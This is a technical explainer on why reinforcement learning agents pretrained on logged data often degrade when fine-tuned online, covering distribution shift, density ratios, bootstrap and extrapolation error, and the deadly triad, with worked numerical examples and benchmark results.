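# Distribution shift and bootstrap error when reinforcement learning moves from logged data to live interaction

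## Learning values from logged data, then from interaction

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot controller, to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. The agent usually learns by trial and error, which is expensive on real machines. Offline-to-online reinforcement learning tries to reduce the number of trials by training the agent in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the agent learns from logged data, a fixed record of what people or earlier controllers did. In the second, called fine-tuning, it continues to learn by acting.

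The switch from logged data to live interaction often goes badly. An agent that performed well at the end of pretraining can get worse as soon as it starts learning from its own experience, and sometimes it does not recover. The usual explanation is a combination of distribution shift and bootstrap error. Distribution shift occurs because a new policy produces data unlike the logs once it acts. Bootstrap error occurs because the agent trains its estimates of future reward towards its other estimates, so one wrong estimate produces more.

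### States, actions and values

In one task from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), a robot arm has to move a drinks can from a large bin into a smaller one. At each time step the agent observes a *state* $s$, which consists of the positions of the robot's hand and the can, and the opening of the gripper. It chooses an *action* $a$, a small motion command. The environment then returns a *reward* $r$, which is 1 when the can lands in the smaller bin and 0 otherwise, and a next state $s'$. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ of one step is called a *transition*.

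The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 now and a success 100 steps away about 0.37, so a quick delivery is worth more than a slow one.

A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The correct Q-function therefore changes when the policy changes, even though the robot and the bins stay the same. For example, closing the gripper on the can has a high value under a policy that then carries the can to the bin, and a value near zero under a policy that drops it.

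### Training estimates towards estimates

One way to learn $Q$ is to run every episode to its end and record the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, notes that this is often much less efficient than the alternative, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates an estimate after a single transition. TD learning relies on the fact that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. For each transition it computes a target

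$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the *current* policy chooses in $s'$. If the episode ends at $s'$, the target is just $r$. The gap between $y$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the *TD error*, and training adjusts the Q-function to make the square of that gap small on average.

Suppose the network assigns 0.50 to closing the gripper, the reward at that step is 0, and the network assigns 0.60 to the next action. The target is 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, so training raises the 0.50 towards 0.594, whether or not the 0.60 was correct. *Bootstrapping* means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate.

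Bootstrapping updates each state's value using the estimate for the next state, so it spreads good estimates backwards efficiently, but it spreads errors the same way. Murphy works through a corridor of three states with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 at the far end. After one episode only the last state has a non-zero value, 1. After the second episode the state before it has 0.9, and after the third the first state has 0.81.

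The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the $a'$ in the target comes from the policy being trained. The log may contain no example of that action in $s'$.

### Target network, replay buffer, actor and critic

In practice $Q$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. If the same network supplied both the estimate and the target, every update would also move the target; Murphy describes such a network as "chasing its own tail". The common remedy is a *target network*, a second copy whose parameters $\bar\theta$ lag behind:

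$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \rho\,\bar\theta + (1-\rho)\,\theta, \qquad \rho \approx 0.999.$$

At that setting the copy closes a little under two thirds of a fixed gap in 1,000 updates. The full training loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the *replay buffer*, which stores transitions that training samples in random batches. The agent can use each transition many times, and random sampling keeps batches from consisting mostly of similar transitions from neighbouring moments of an episode. The buffer also makes the two-stage recipe easy to set up, since an engineer can load the logs into the same buffer that later receives new experience.

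An agent with four possible actions could compare four Q-values and take the largest. The arm's motion commands vary continuously, so that comparison is not available. *Actor-critic* methods therefore train two networks. The *critic* is the Q-function. The *actor* is the policy, and training adjusts it to output actions that score well under the critic. The updates alternate:

1. The critic update draws transitions from the buffer, takes $a'$ from the actor, and reduces the loss above.
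2. The actor update draws states from the buffer and shifts the policy towards actions with higher $Q_\theta(s,a)$.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm of this kind, adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices somewhat random.

The actor update uses the critic's scores, not the rewards themselves. If the critic overestimates the value of an action, the update makes the actor more likely to choose it. During interaction, the robot will eventually try that action and the reward will correct the critic, but during pretraining the robot doesn't try any actions.

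### Whose data the agent learns from

*On-policy* methods learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from transitions that other policies produced, so they can reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer. In *offline* learning, the agent learns only from a fixed *offline dataset* and never interacts with the environment.

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the dataset. It is often a mixture that nobody can write down explicitly. For example, the behaviour policy for one of the can task datasets combines the behaviour of six human operators, who gave 300 demonstrations between them. Mandlekar and colleagues sorted these operators into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs.

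Murphy states the classical convergence result for Q-learning, an off-policy method whose target uses the next action with the highest estimated value. With one table entry per state-action pair and suitably shrinking step sizes, the estimates converge to the correct values, provided that every pair is visited infinitely often. A fixed log of a few hundred demonstrations falls far short of that last condition.

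### Why train in two stages

The case for pretraining on logged data is mostly that it reduces how much new data an agent must collect. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *AWAC* that most algorithms collect their data from scratch for every new policy, which quickly becomes impractical on physical robots. Sparse rewards make learning from scratch even harder. A robot arm that begins with random motions may never drop a can into the right bin, in which case every reward it receives is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. When Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) compared methods on simulated tasks with sparse rewards in *D4RL*, many agents that learned only from logs outperformed a SAC agent that learned by interaction.

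The case for fine-tuning is that logs limit what an agent can learn. If no operator ever tried a faster grasp, the agent has to try it to find out whether it works. The logged behaviour may also be mediocre throughout.

Fine-tuning usually relies on off-policy methods because they learn faster. In a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Nair and colleagues found on-policy methods about ten times slower than off-policy actor-critic methods, even with access to the same prior data. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) describes recent systems that apply the two-stage recipe to large general-purpose robot policies, but criticizes work on these systems for mainly reporting final performance and not examining whether the value estimates are stable.

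### A short history

Learning from a fixed dataset was first called batch reinforcement learning. An early neural-network version, which Murphy dates to 2005, refits the whole Q-function at each round of bootstrapping. Deep offline methods followed, starting in 2018, when Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup published a method for off-policy learning without exploration.

A year later, according to Fu and colleagues, Aviral Kumar and colleagues showed that standard off-policy algorithms can produce diverging Q-values even when the log contains only expert behaviour. Many early remedies kept the new policy close to the policy that generated the log.

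AWAC, in 2020, was an early method built for both learning from logged data and fine-tuning through interaction. Nair and colleagues tested several existing algorithms on HalfCheetah, giving them 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories. SAC did about as well with these logs in its buffer as without them. When they also started SAC from a policy that imitated the demonstrations, performance dipped at the start of fine-tuning. An offline method that kept its policy firmly close to the data started much higher but then improved very slowly. AWAC uses a softer constraint to avoid both the early dip and the slow improvement.

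Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, blame a joint shift in states and actions. The fine-tuned agent reaches situations that the logs do not cover, its Q-values there are inaccurate, and updates that bootstrap from them push the policy in arbitrary directions. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the shift away from the dataset as the problem the field faces.

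### The test suites

Most of the evidence comes from simulators, because a new policy takes actions that are not in the log, and someone has to run it to find out how well it performs. Three simulator suites appear repeatedly.

| Suite | Task | Logged data |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | Make a simulated body run, hop or walk, with frequent rewards | Random, half-trained and expert policies, alone or mixed |
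| D4RL AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze, with a reward only at the goal | Walks between various points, which the agent must join into a route |
| D4RL Kitchen | Complete four jobs with a robot arm, such as opening a microwave | Human demonstrations, some covering only part of the task |
| D4RL Adroit | Use a simulated hand to turn a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball | 25 human demonstrations per task, or data from trained policies |
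| Robomimic | Lift a cube, move a can, fit a nut on a rod, and harder assembly and two-arm tasks | Human demonstrations, plus machine-generated data for the two easiest tasks |
| OGBench | Navigate mazes, arrange blocks and objects, solve button puzzles with a robot arm | Largely undirected behaviour from scripted or trained controllers |

D4RL scores run from 0, the return of a random policy, to roughly 100, the return of an expert or an estimate of the best possible score. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) say D4RL is still the default offline benchmark, although its original datasets depend on unmaintained software. They have regenerated its tasks on current software, but the new data differ from the old, so comparing scores across the two versions takes some care. Fine-tuning studies also adapt the tasks. For example, *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning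 Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) uses a version of Adroit that rewards only success and supplements the 25 demonstrations with a policy's imitations of them.

Offline reinforcement learning does not always give the best starting policy. In Mandlekar and colleagues' Robomimic tests, plain imitation succeeded 95% of the time when trained on 200 demonstrations of the Can task by one experienced operator. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method, succeeded 38% of the time on the same data.

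*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark suite designed for agents that must reach any goal on request. It also has 410 single-task versions, each with one fixed goal and ordinary rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) and other studies of reward-maximising agents use these versions.

### The puzzle

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed in earlier results that more effective offline methods tended to produce policies that fine-tuned worse, even on the same task. In their own test on a simulated pick-and-place problem, four offline methods all began fine-tuning at about half the maximum normalised return, but this score did not predict what followed. CQL lost this initial performance and needed a large amount of interaction to regain it, while the other three improved slowly.

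Nakamoto and colleagues also observed that agents that start from scratch, with the logs in their replay buffer, seem to improve significantly faster during interaction than pretrained agents. Agents trained this way must begin by acting with an untrained policy, which may be unacceptable on a real robot. Three years earlier, Nair and colleagues had seen almost no benefit from putting logs in the buffer, so the details of training evidently matter. Still, the comparison raises doubts about pretraining, and *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again cites cases in which fine-tuning a pretrained agent ends up worse than training from scratch.

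Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, tested the critic separately from the policy. On six tasks from Robomimic and OGBench, they started every agent from the same pretrained policy and gave some a pretrained Q-function and others a randomly initialized one. The pretrained Q-function improved performance little or not at all, and on several tasks made it worse. A good policy can therefore be worth keeping even when the value estimates learned from the same logs are not.

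## How the new policy's data differ from the logged data

Pretraining fits the Q-function to situations that other policies ran into. During fine-tuning the agent's own policy determines which situations come up. To compare the two, let $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The *discounted state-action distribution* adds these probabilities up over time, with the same discounting as the return:

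$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, d_t^\pi(s,a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total equal to 1. Lee and colleagues leave it out, which makes no difference to ratios. They write $d^{\text{off}}(s,a)$ for the distribution of the logged samples and $d^{\text{on}}(s,a)$ for the distribution of the samples that the agent collects during fine-tuning. The distribution shift is the difference between the two. For a single pair, the *density ratio* gives its size:

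$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}.$$

A ratio of 10 means that the pair comes up ten times as often during interaction as in the logs.

### New actions, then new states

How often a pair occurs depends on how often the agent is in the state and how often it then takes the action. The ratio therefore splits into two factors:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s)}{d^{\text{off}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi^{\text{on}}(a \mid s)}{\pi^{\text{off}}(a \mid s)}.$$

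Suppose the human operators in the can task always lifted the can before moving it sideways, but the new policy drags it sideways without lifting it. At first, only the action is new. A second later, the can is leaning against the wall of the bin, where no operator ever left it. The state is now new too, so even a motion the operators often used would form a state-action pair that is not in the logged data.

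*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the shift in actions is unavoidable, since training aims to find a policy that acts differently from the behaviour policy. Even very small differences in action can shift the distribution of states, because their effects accumulate over an episode.

The robot and the bins stay the same. If the gripper wore smooth and began to drop cans, that would be a change in the environment. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) defines such a change as one where, for some state-action pairs, the next-state probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ differ between the system that produced the logs and the one the agent now controls. Some logged transitions are then misleading about what an action does. When only the policy changes, all the logged transitions remain accurate, but their frequencies don't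 match those the new policy would produce.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the environment is identical in both phases of the standard setting. Terminology varies, however. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves "distributional shift" for changes in some mechanism, such as the dynamics or the rewards, and separately classifies mismatches that arise from ordinary policy learning.

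### How fast the ratio grows

Suppose that in some state the operators pushed the can sideways 5% of the time, and the new policy does so 90% of the time. The ratio for that action is 18. Suppose also that the percentages are the same in the next two states.

| Sideways pushes in a row | Share of logged episodes | Share of new episodes | Ratio | Expected number in 300 logged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
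| 1 | 5% | 90% | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 81% | 324 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 73% | 5,832 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 66% | 104,976 | 0.002 |

In most of its episodes, the new policy pushes three times in a row, a sequence that a log of 300 demonstrations almost certainly does not contain. Conversely, the operators make three of their usual moves in a row in 86% of logged episodes, while the new policy does so in one episode in a thousand.

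The ratios multiply because the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps. In the formula that Wibowo and colleagues review, each step contributes one factor for the policies and one for the dynamics, and the dynamics factor is 1 when the environment has not changed. The product is the ratio for a whole sequence of actions, and it equals the density ratio of the final state only if no other sequence leads there. If the operators often reached the same position by another route, the density ratio is much smaller than this product.

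### Rare data and absent data

Fifteen examples of a sideways push are few, but they record what really happened. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses the term "training mismatch" for the case in which the log contains enough examples but the training loss gives them little weight because other behaviour dominates the batches. An engineer could respond by weighting each of these examples 18 times as heavily, though the estimate would be noisy because it would depend on few samples.

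The log probably contains no examples of three pushes in a row, however, so there is nothing to reweight. The network still outputs a value based on similar pairs it has seen. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that this value may be arbitrarily bad if the data contain nothing sufficiently similar.

The density ratio is undefined where the logged distribution is zero. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets it to zero there by convention, which rules out extrapolation beyond the dataset. This is sensible for an agent that will never collect more data, but an agent in fine-tuning may now be producing the state-action pairs that the convention excludes.

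In their robotics paper *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) call the problem "support mismatch", meaning that the critic has no valid estimates for the states that the current policy visits. They normally add a small batch of the robot's own trial runs to the logs before full fine-tuning. When they skipped this phase in simulated manipulation tasks, performance fell as soon as online training began. They conclude that the initial shift is the main cause of instability. The test only partly supports this conclusion, because the skipped phase also gives the actor and the critic extra training.

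### What makes the shift large

A pretrained policy that is much better than the behaviour policy must behave differently from it. Lee and colleagues give the example of CQL, which can learn to make a simulated robot run from a log of purely random motions. Large improvements are common in the benchmarks. Li and colleagues compared pretrained policies with the average return of their datasets in 63 combinations of dataset and pretraining method. The policy was clearly better in 32 and clearly worse in 23. The worse policies also depart from the logs, because an agent that copies a demonstration badly ends up in states the demonstrator avoided.

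Any departure from the logged behaviour is more serious when the dataset is narrow. If a single policy produced all the logs, they cover only states close to its usual path, and a small change in behaviour is enough to reach states outside the data.

Small differences have more time to accumulate in long tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial, explains this with an agent trained by imitation, assuming that the agent makes few mistakes in familiar states. At each of $H$ steps, a mistake may take the agent into an unfamiliar state, where its low error rate no longer applies and it may stay lost until the episode ends. With about $H$ chances to get lost and up to $H$ steps lost each time, the total error can grow with $H^2$. If the agent has a 1% chance of getting lost at each step and never recovers, it spends on average about 11 steps of a 50-step episode in unfamiliar states,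 and about 37 of a 100-step episode.

*GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, derives an upper limit on the drift for a policy that stays close to a reference policy in every state. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most 1 percentage point in each state, the probability of being in any given set of states can differ by at most 1 point after one step, 2 after two, and so on. The limit is useful for short tasks, but after 100 steps it allows the two policies to have no states in common.

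### The feedback loop

During pretraining, the data stay fixed while the policy changes. Once interaction begins, each policy change also changes the data, because the new policy reaches different states and adds transitions from those states to the buffer. The critic then learns from this buffer, and its new scores change the policy again.

This loop can correct errors, since the robot now tries the actions whose values the critic overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even be useful here, because it leads the agent to collect data where its estimates are uncertain.

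The loop can also amplify errors. Lee and colleagues describe a critic that is too optimistic about unfamiliar actions in new states. The actor learns to prefer those actions, which take the agent further from the logged states and into regions where the critic is even less accurate. A bad policy update is easy to correct if its consequences soon show up in the rewards, but in a task with one reward at the end, the policy may change many times before any informative reward arrives.

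One consequence of the loop is that $d^{\text{on}}$ does not describe a single policy. Lee and colleagues remark that it corresponds to the mixture of all policies that have acted since fine-tuning began. If policy $\pi_k$ contributed $n_k$ of the $n$ new transitions, then, leaving discounting aside,

$$d^{\text{on}}(s,a) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, d^{\pi_k}(s,a).$$

The mixture of data in the buffer changes with every update, and the older data come from policies the agent no longer uses. Even a buffer with no logged data therefore differs from what the current policy would produce.

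### Comparing samples directly

One way to measure the shift is to train a generative model on the logged pairs and compute how probable new pairs are under that model. Lee and colleagues did this in 2021 with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs and also yields an estimate of their probability. They trained it on HalfCheetah data from a random policy and compared the log-likelihoods of logged samples with those of samples collected by a CQL agent trained on the same log. The model separated the two groups clearly, though they give no figure for the gap.

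The test confirms the shift in a case where one would expect a large one, since the logged robot flailed and the trained agent could run. It does not separate new states from new actions. A state-action pair with a low likelihood may still have an accurate Q-value, and the likelihoods of new samples do not show which logged states the agent no longer visits.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, later compared several datasets for a simulated two-legged walker. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map in a way that tends to keep similar points together. With random logs, the agent's data differed visibly from the logs at the start of fine-tuning. With logs from a half-trained policy, or from the whole course of its training, the two sets looked similar at the start but different by the end. The new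 data therefore do not always differ greatly from the logs at the moment of the switch. This evidence is only visual, because distances between groups on a t-SNE map do not reliably measure how different the groups are.

*Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator of artificial transitions on logged data and compares its states with those from real interaction. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.85 for a hopping robot with random logs, 0.98 for a medium-sized AntMaze task and 0.40 for opening a door with human demonstrations. Steering the generator towards the agent's current states reduced these figures to 0.73, 0.91 and 0.24 respectively. All of the figures include the generator's own errors, so they measure the gap between the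 logs and the new data only indirectly.

The shift can also be measured in the opposite direction, with less computation, by calculating how probable a logged action is under the current policy. In *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lee and Park (2025) start with the full quantity $d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, then drop the state term $d^\pi(s)$ because it is generally intractable and relying on it might discourage exploration. The remaining term covers only the action part of the shift, so a logged action can get a high score even if the current policy never reaches the state in which it occurred.

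Averages can also hide the shift. If the new policy raises the share of sideways pushes from 5% to 90% in one state and lowers it from 95% to 10% in another, equally common state, the overall share stays at 50%. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) reports a related effect in data on students dropping out of online courses. The distribution of the best choices differed between the logged and the test data by only 0.063 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by much more in comparisons among similar states. Results were poor because the recorded information about each student did not identify the best choice reliably enough; the study did not find that the local shift was the main reason.

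### Ratios and TD errors

A network can learn the density ratio without modelling either distribution. Lee and colleagues train one to distinguish offline samples from online ones, and use its output to decide which transitions to replay. A classifier works similarly. If it is trained on equal numbers of old and new samples and correctly gives a pair a 90% chance of being new, the pair's ratio is 9. The network has few new samples to learn from early in fine-tuning, and the correct ratios change as the policy does. For pairs unlike any in the logs, its output is an extrapolation.

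Theoretical work often bounds performance using the *concentrability coefficient*, the largest ratio over all states. Liu and colleagues define it as a number $C$ such that $d^\pi(s)/d^{\text{off}}(s) \le C$ for every state, and note that it can be very large when the logs cover the states poorly. In the example above, a state that the agent can reach only by three sideways pushes requires a $C$ of at least 5,832. If the policy can reach even one state that is missing from the logs, the coefficient is infinite, however rarely the policy goes there. In most practical tasks nobody can compute the coefficient, because that would require knowing both distributions at every state.

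It does show how much a little new data can help. For a buffer with $N$ logged transitions and $n$ from the current policy, Liu and colleagues replace $C$ with

$$\tilde C = \frac{(n+N)\,C}{N+nC}.$$

Adding 1,000 new transitions to a million logged ones lowers a coefficient of 5,832 to about 854, and even an infinite one to 1,001. These coefficients compare the distributions behind the samples, not the samples themselves, so 1,000 actual transitions may still miss many of the states that matter.

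Computing TD errors separately on logged and new data measures one effect of the shift on the critic. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* did this on a Kitchen task, with logged data making up 0, 5, 10 or 25% of each training batch. The TD error on new data stayed small in every case, but the error on logged data grew substantially as their share fell, so monitoring only the new data would have missed the problem.

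Li and colleagues found the same kind of damage after they stopped training on the logged data. In one example, where the pretrained policy was worse than the dataset, the squared TD error on logged data rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and the Q-values diverged. In another, where the policy was better than the dataset, the error peaked near 100 and the Q-values did not diverge. Squared errors depend on the scale of the rewards, so they are hard to compare across tasks.

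The TD error only compares one estimate with another, so it can be small even when the values are wrong. In the earlier gripper example, the error falls to zero once training has raised the first estimate to its target of 0.594, even if both actions lead to a dropped can and have a true value of zero.

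## How one wrong estimate spreads through the value function

Each bootstrapped target uses the estimated value of the action that the current policy would choose next. If that action is missing from the log, its estimate may be wrong, and bootstrapping can carry the error back to states that the log covers well.

### An error at the end of a corridor

The corridor from earlier has three states, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In every logged episode the agent takes action $a$ three times and receives a reward of 1 at the end. The correct values of $a$ are therefore 0.81 in the first state, 0.9 in the second and 1 in the third.

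The third state also has an action $b$, which ends the episode without a reward. Its true value is 0, but the log contains no example of it, and the network happens to output 2. Suppose the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training then goes wrong as follows:

1. A logged transition leads from the second state to the third. To compute the target, the policy chooses $b$ in the third state, because 2 is higher than 1.
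2. The target for $a$ in the second state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, where 0.9 would be correct.
3. The target for $a$ in the first state becomes 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, where 0.81 would be correct.

Both upstream estimates are twice as high as they should be, although the log has plenty of accurate data on both states. The TD error on every logged transition is zero because each estimate matches its target. Only the estimate for $b$ has a nonzero TD error, and the log has no transition that could reveal it. An agent that follows these estimates walks to the third state, takes $b$ and receives no reward.

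### How large the error can get

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the process with a recursion. In round $k$, training fits a new Q-function $Q_k$ to targets computed from the previous one, $Q_{k-1}$. The total error $\zeta_k(s,a)$ is the distance between $Q_k(s,a)$ and the value under the best possible policy. The *Bellman error* $\delta_k(s,a)$ is the distance between $Q_k(s,a)$ and its target, averaged over the possible next states. Then

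$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

The total error is at most the new Bellman error plus $\gamma$ times the largest error at the next step. That largest error is taken over all actions, including those missing from the log, and training never directly reduces the Bellman error for the missing ones.

If the Bellman error is the same constant $\delta$ everywhere and in every round, repeated use of the inequality gives

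$$\delta\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The per-step error can grow by a factor of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In a task with a single reward of 1 at the end, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which equals the highest possible return.

That worst case assumes that all the errors have the same sign. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analyzes random errors in a deterministic task without discounting, where the final value is known. Along the path a fixed policy takes, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the TD errors from that state to the end. If the TD errors average zero and are only weakly correlated, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. TD errors of about 0.01 then add up to about 0.1 over 100 steps and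 0.2 over 400.

Discounting stops this growth after roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With independent errors and $\gamma = 0.99$, the typical total error settles at about 7 times the error per step. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the errors are random or mostly in one direction.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured how errors accumulate in a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a line. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the lock evenly, so unfamiliar actions did not contribute to the errors.

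One agent bootstrapped after every step and another after every 64 steps. Their TD errors were similar, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much less accurate, and the value errors increased with distance from the end of the task. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all. Bootstrapping over long tasks is therefore difficult even when the data cover everything. Unfamiliar actions add large errors, mostly overestimates, because the policy favors actions with high estimated values.

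### Why random errors become overestimates

A network can overestimate or underestimate the value of an unfamiliar action, but taking the maximum over actions tends to select an overestimate. Suppose a state has ten actions that are all worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest estimate then averages about 0.65, so a target that uses it is about 0.15 too high on average. With only two actions, the excess would be about 0.06.

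If ten such actions are available at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess can accumulate to about 15 in a task where the correct values are around 0.5.

Underestimates do not spread in this way. If the network had output −2 for $b$ in the corridor, the policy would have chosen $a$ in the third state and all the upstream values would have been correct.

Training an actor to score well under the critic has a similar effect. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) describes this as effectively an adversarial search for overestimated values. The search tends to end at unfamiliar actions because training has corrected the critic's errors only for actions in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic estimates of unseen state-action pairs. They similarly argue that this error need not be positive on average, but maximisation turns it into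 a persistent overestimate.

### Updates that change other values

A neural network's value estimates all depend on the same parameters, so an update for one state can change the values of others, whereas an update to a table of values changes only one entry.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example from earlier theoretical work to show how this can go wrong. A single weight $w$ determines both value estimates, which are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. The first state leads to the second, so its target is $\gamma \times 2w$.

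With $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state's estimate is 1 and its target is 1.8. Training raises $w$ to close the gap. But raising $w$ by 0.1 raises the first state's estimate by 0.1 and the second state's by 0.2, which raises the target by 0.18, so the gap widens. Each update changes $w$ in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)w$, so for any $\gamma$ above 0.5 the weight grows without limit.

This happens if training updates only the first state. An agent that learned from its own visits would update the second state several times for each update of the first, and those updates would bring $w$ back towards 0. Data from another policy may include too few visits to the second state to do this.

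The failure requires shared parameters (*function approximation*), bootstrapping, and off-policy data, a combination Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the *deadly triad*. If each state had its own table entry, updating the first state would not change the second. If the target were the actual return of 0, it would stay fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Q-learning with a neural network combines all three.

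According to Murphy, TD learning converges to a good approximation when the data is on-policy and the estimates are linear in their parameters. He says it can diverge in other cases because training also moves the targets, so bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, study whether an update is approximately a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two Q-functions closer together. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) derives a condition for divergence on a fixed dataset. The condition compares how much an update raises the values of logged state-action pairs with how much it raises the values of the policy's next actions, and it holds late in training and for very small update steps.

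Suppose that raising the value of a single logged pair by 1 raises the value of the next action by $c$. The values diverge if $\gamma c$ is greater than 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens when $c$ is above about 1.01. In the two-state example, $c$ is 2.

Complete divergence seems to be rare when the agent collects its own data. Van Hasselt and colleagues tried 336 configurations of deep Q-learning on each of 57 Atari video games. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ set to 0.99, no correct value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Estimates often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100, and no run produced an infinite value. An agent with only a fixed log gets no new data to help it recover.

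### Failing on the data that another agent learns from

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three causes. Two of them, absent data and mismatched training weights, appeared in the example of the sideways pushes. The third is *model bias*, a misleading record of what an action leads to. Suppose the gripper holds the can in half of all attempts, but the log contains only one attempt, which succeeded. The value learned from the log is then the value of a grip that always holds. If an action always has the same outcome, one example is enough to avoid this bias.

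"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" tested how serious extrapolation error is on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each experiment, one agent learned only from the transitions that another agent had collected over a million steps. Both used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method.

One log contained another agent's entire training history, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to vary the data. The offline agent's value estimates were still highly unstable, and it performed worse than the agent that had produced the log. A second log came from a trained expert. The offline agent soon learned to take actions that the expert did not, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

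In the most informative experiment, two agents trained at the same time. Only one interacted with the environment, but both learned from its replay buffer with the same algorithm. The interacting agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the other agent's diverged, and that agent performed much worse in every trial.

The same data were good enough for the interacting agent, so poor data cannot explain this result. But the two agents started with different networks, so they overestimated different actions. When the interacting agent overestimated an action, it tried the action, and the result went into the buffer. The actions the other agent overestimated might never appear there.

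More data from the same policy may not correct wrong value estimates. Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert logs from HalfCheetah. The returns were negative while the Q-values were very large and positive, and adding more samples did not eliminate the overestimation. Standard methods often did well on logs from a random policy, where every action is in-distribution.

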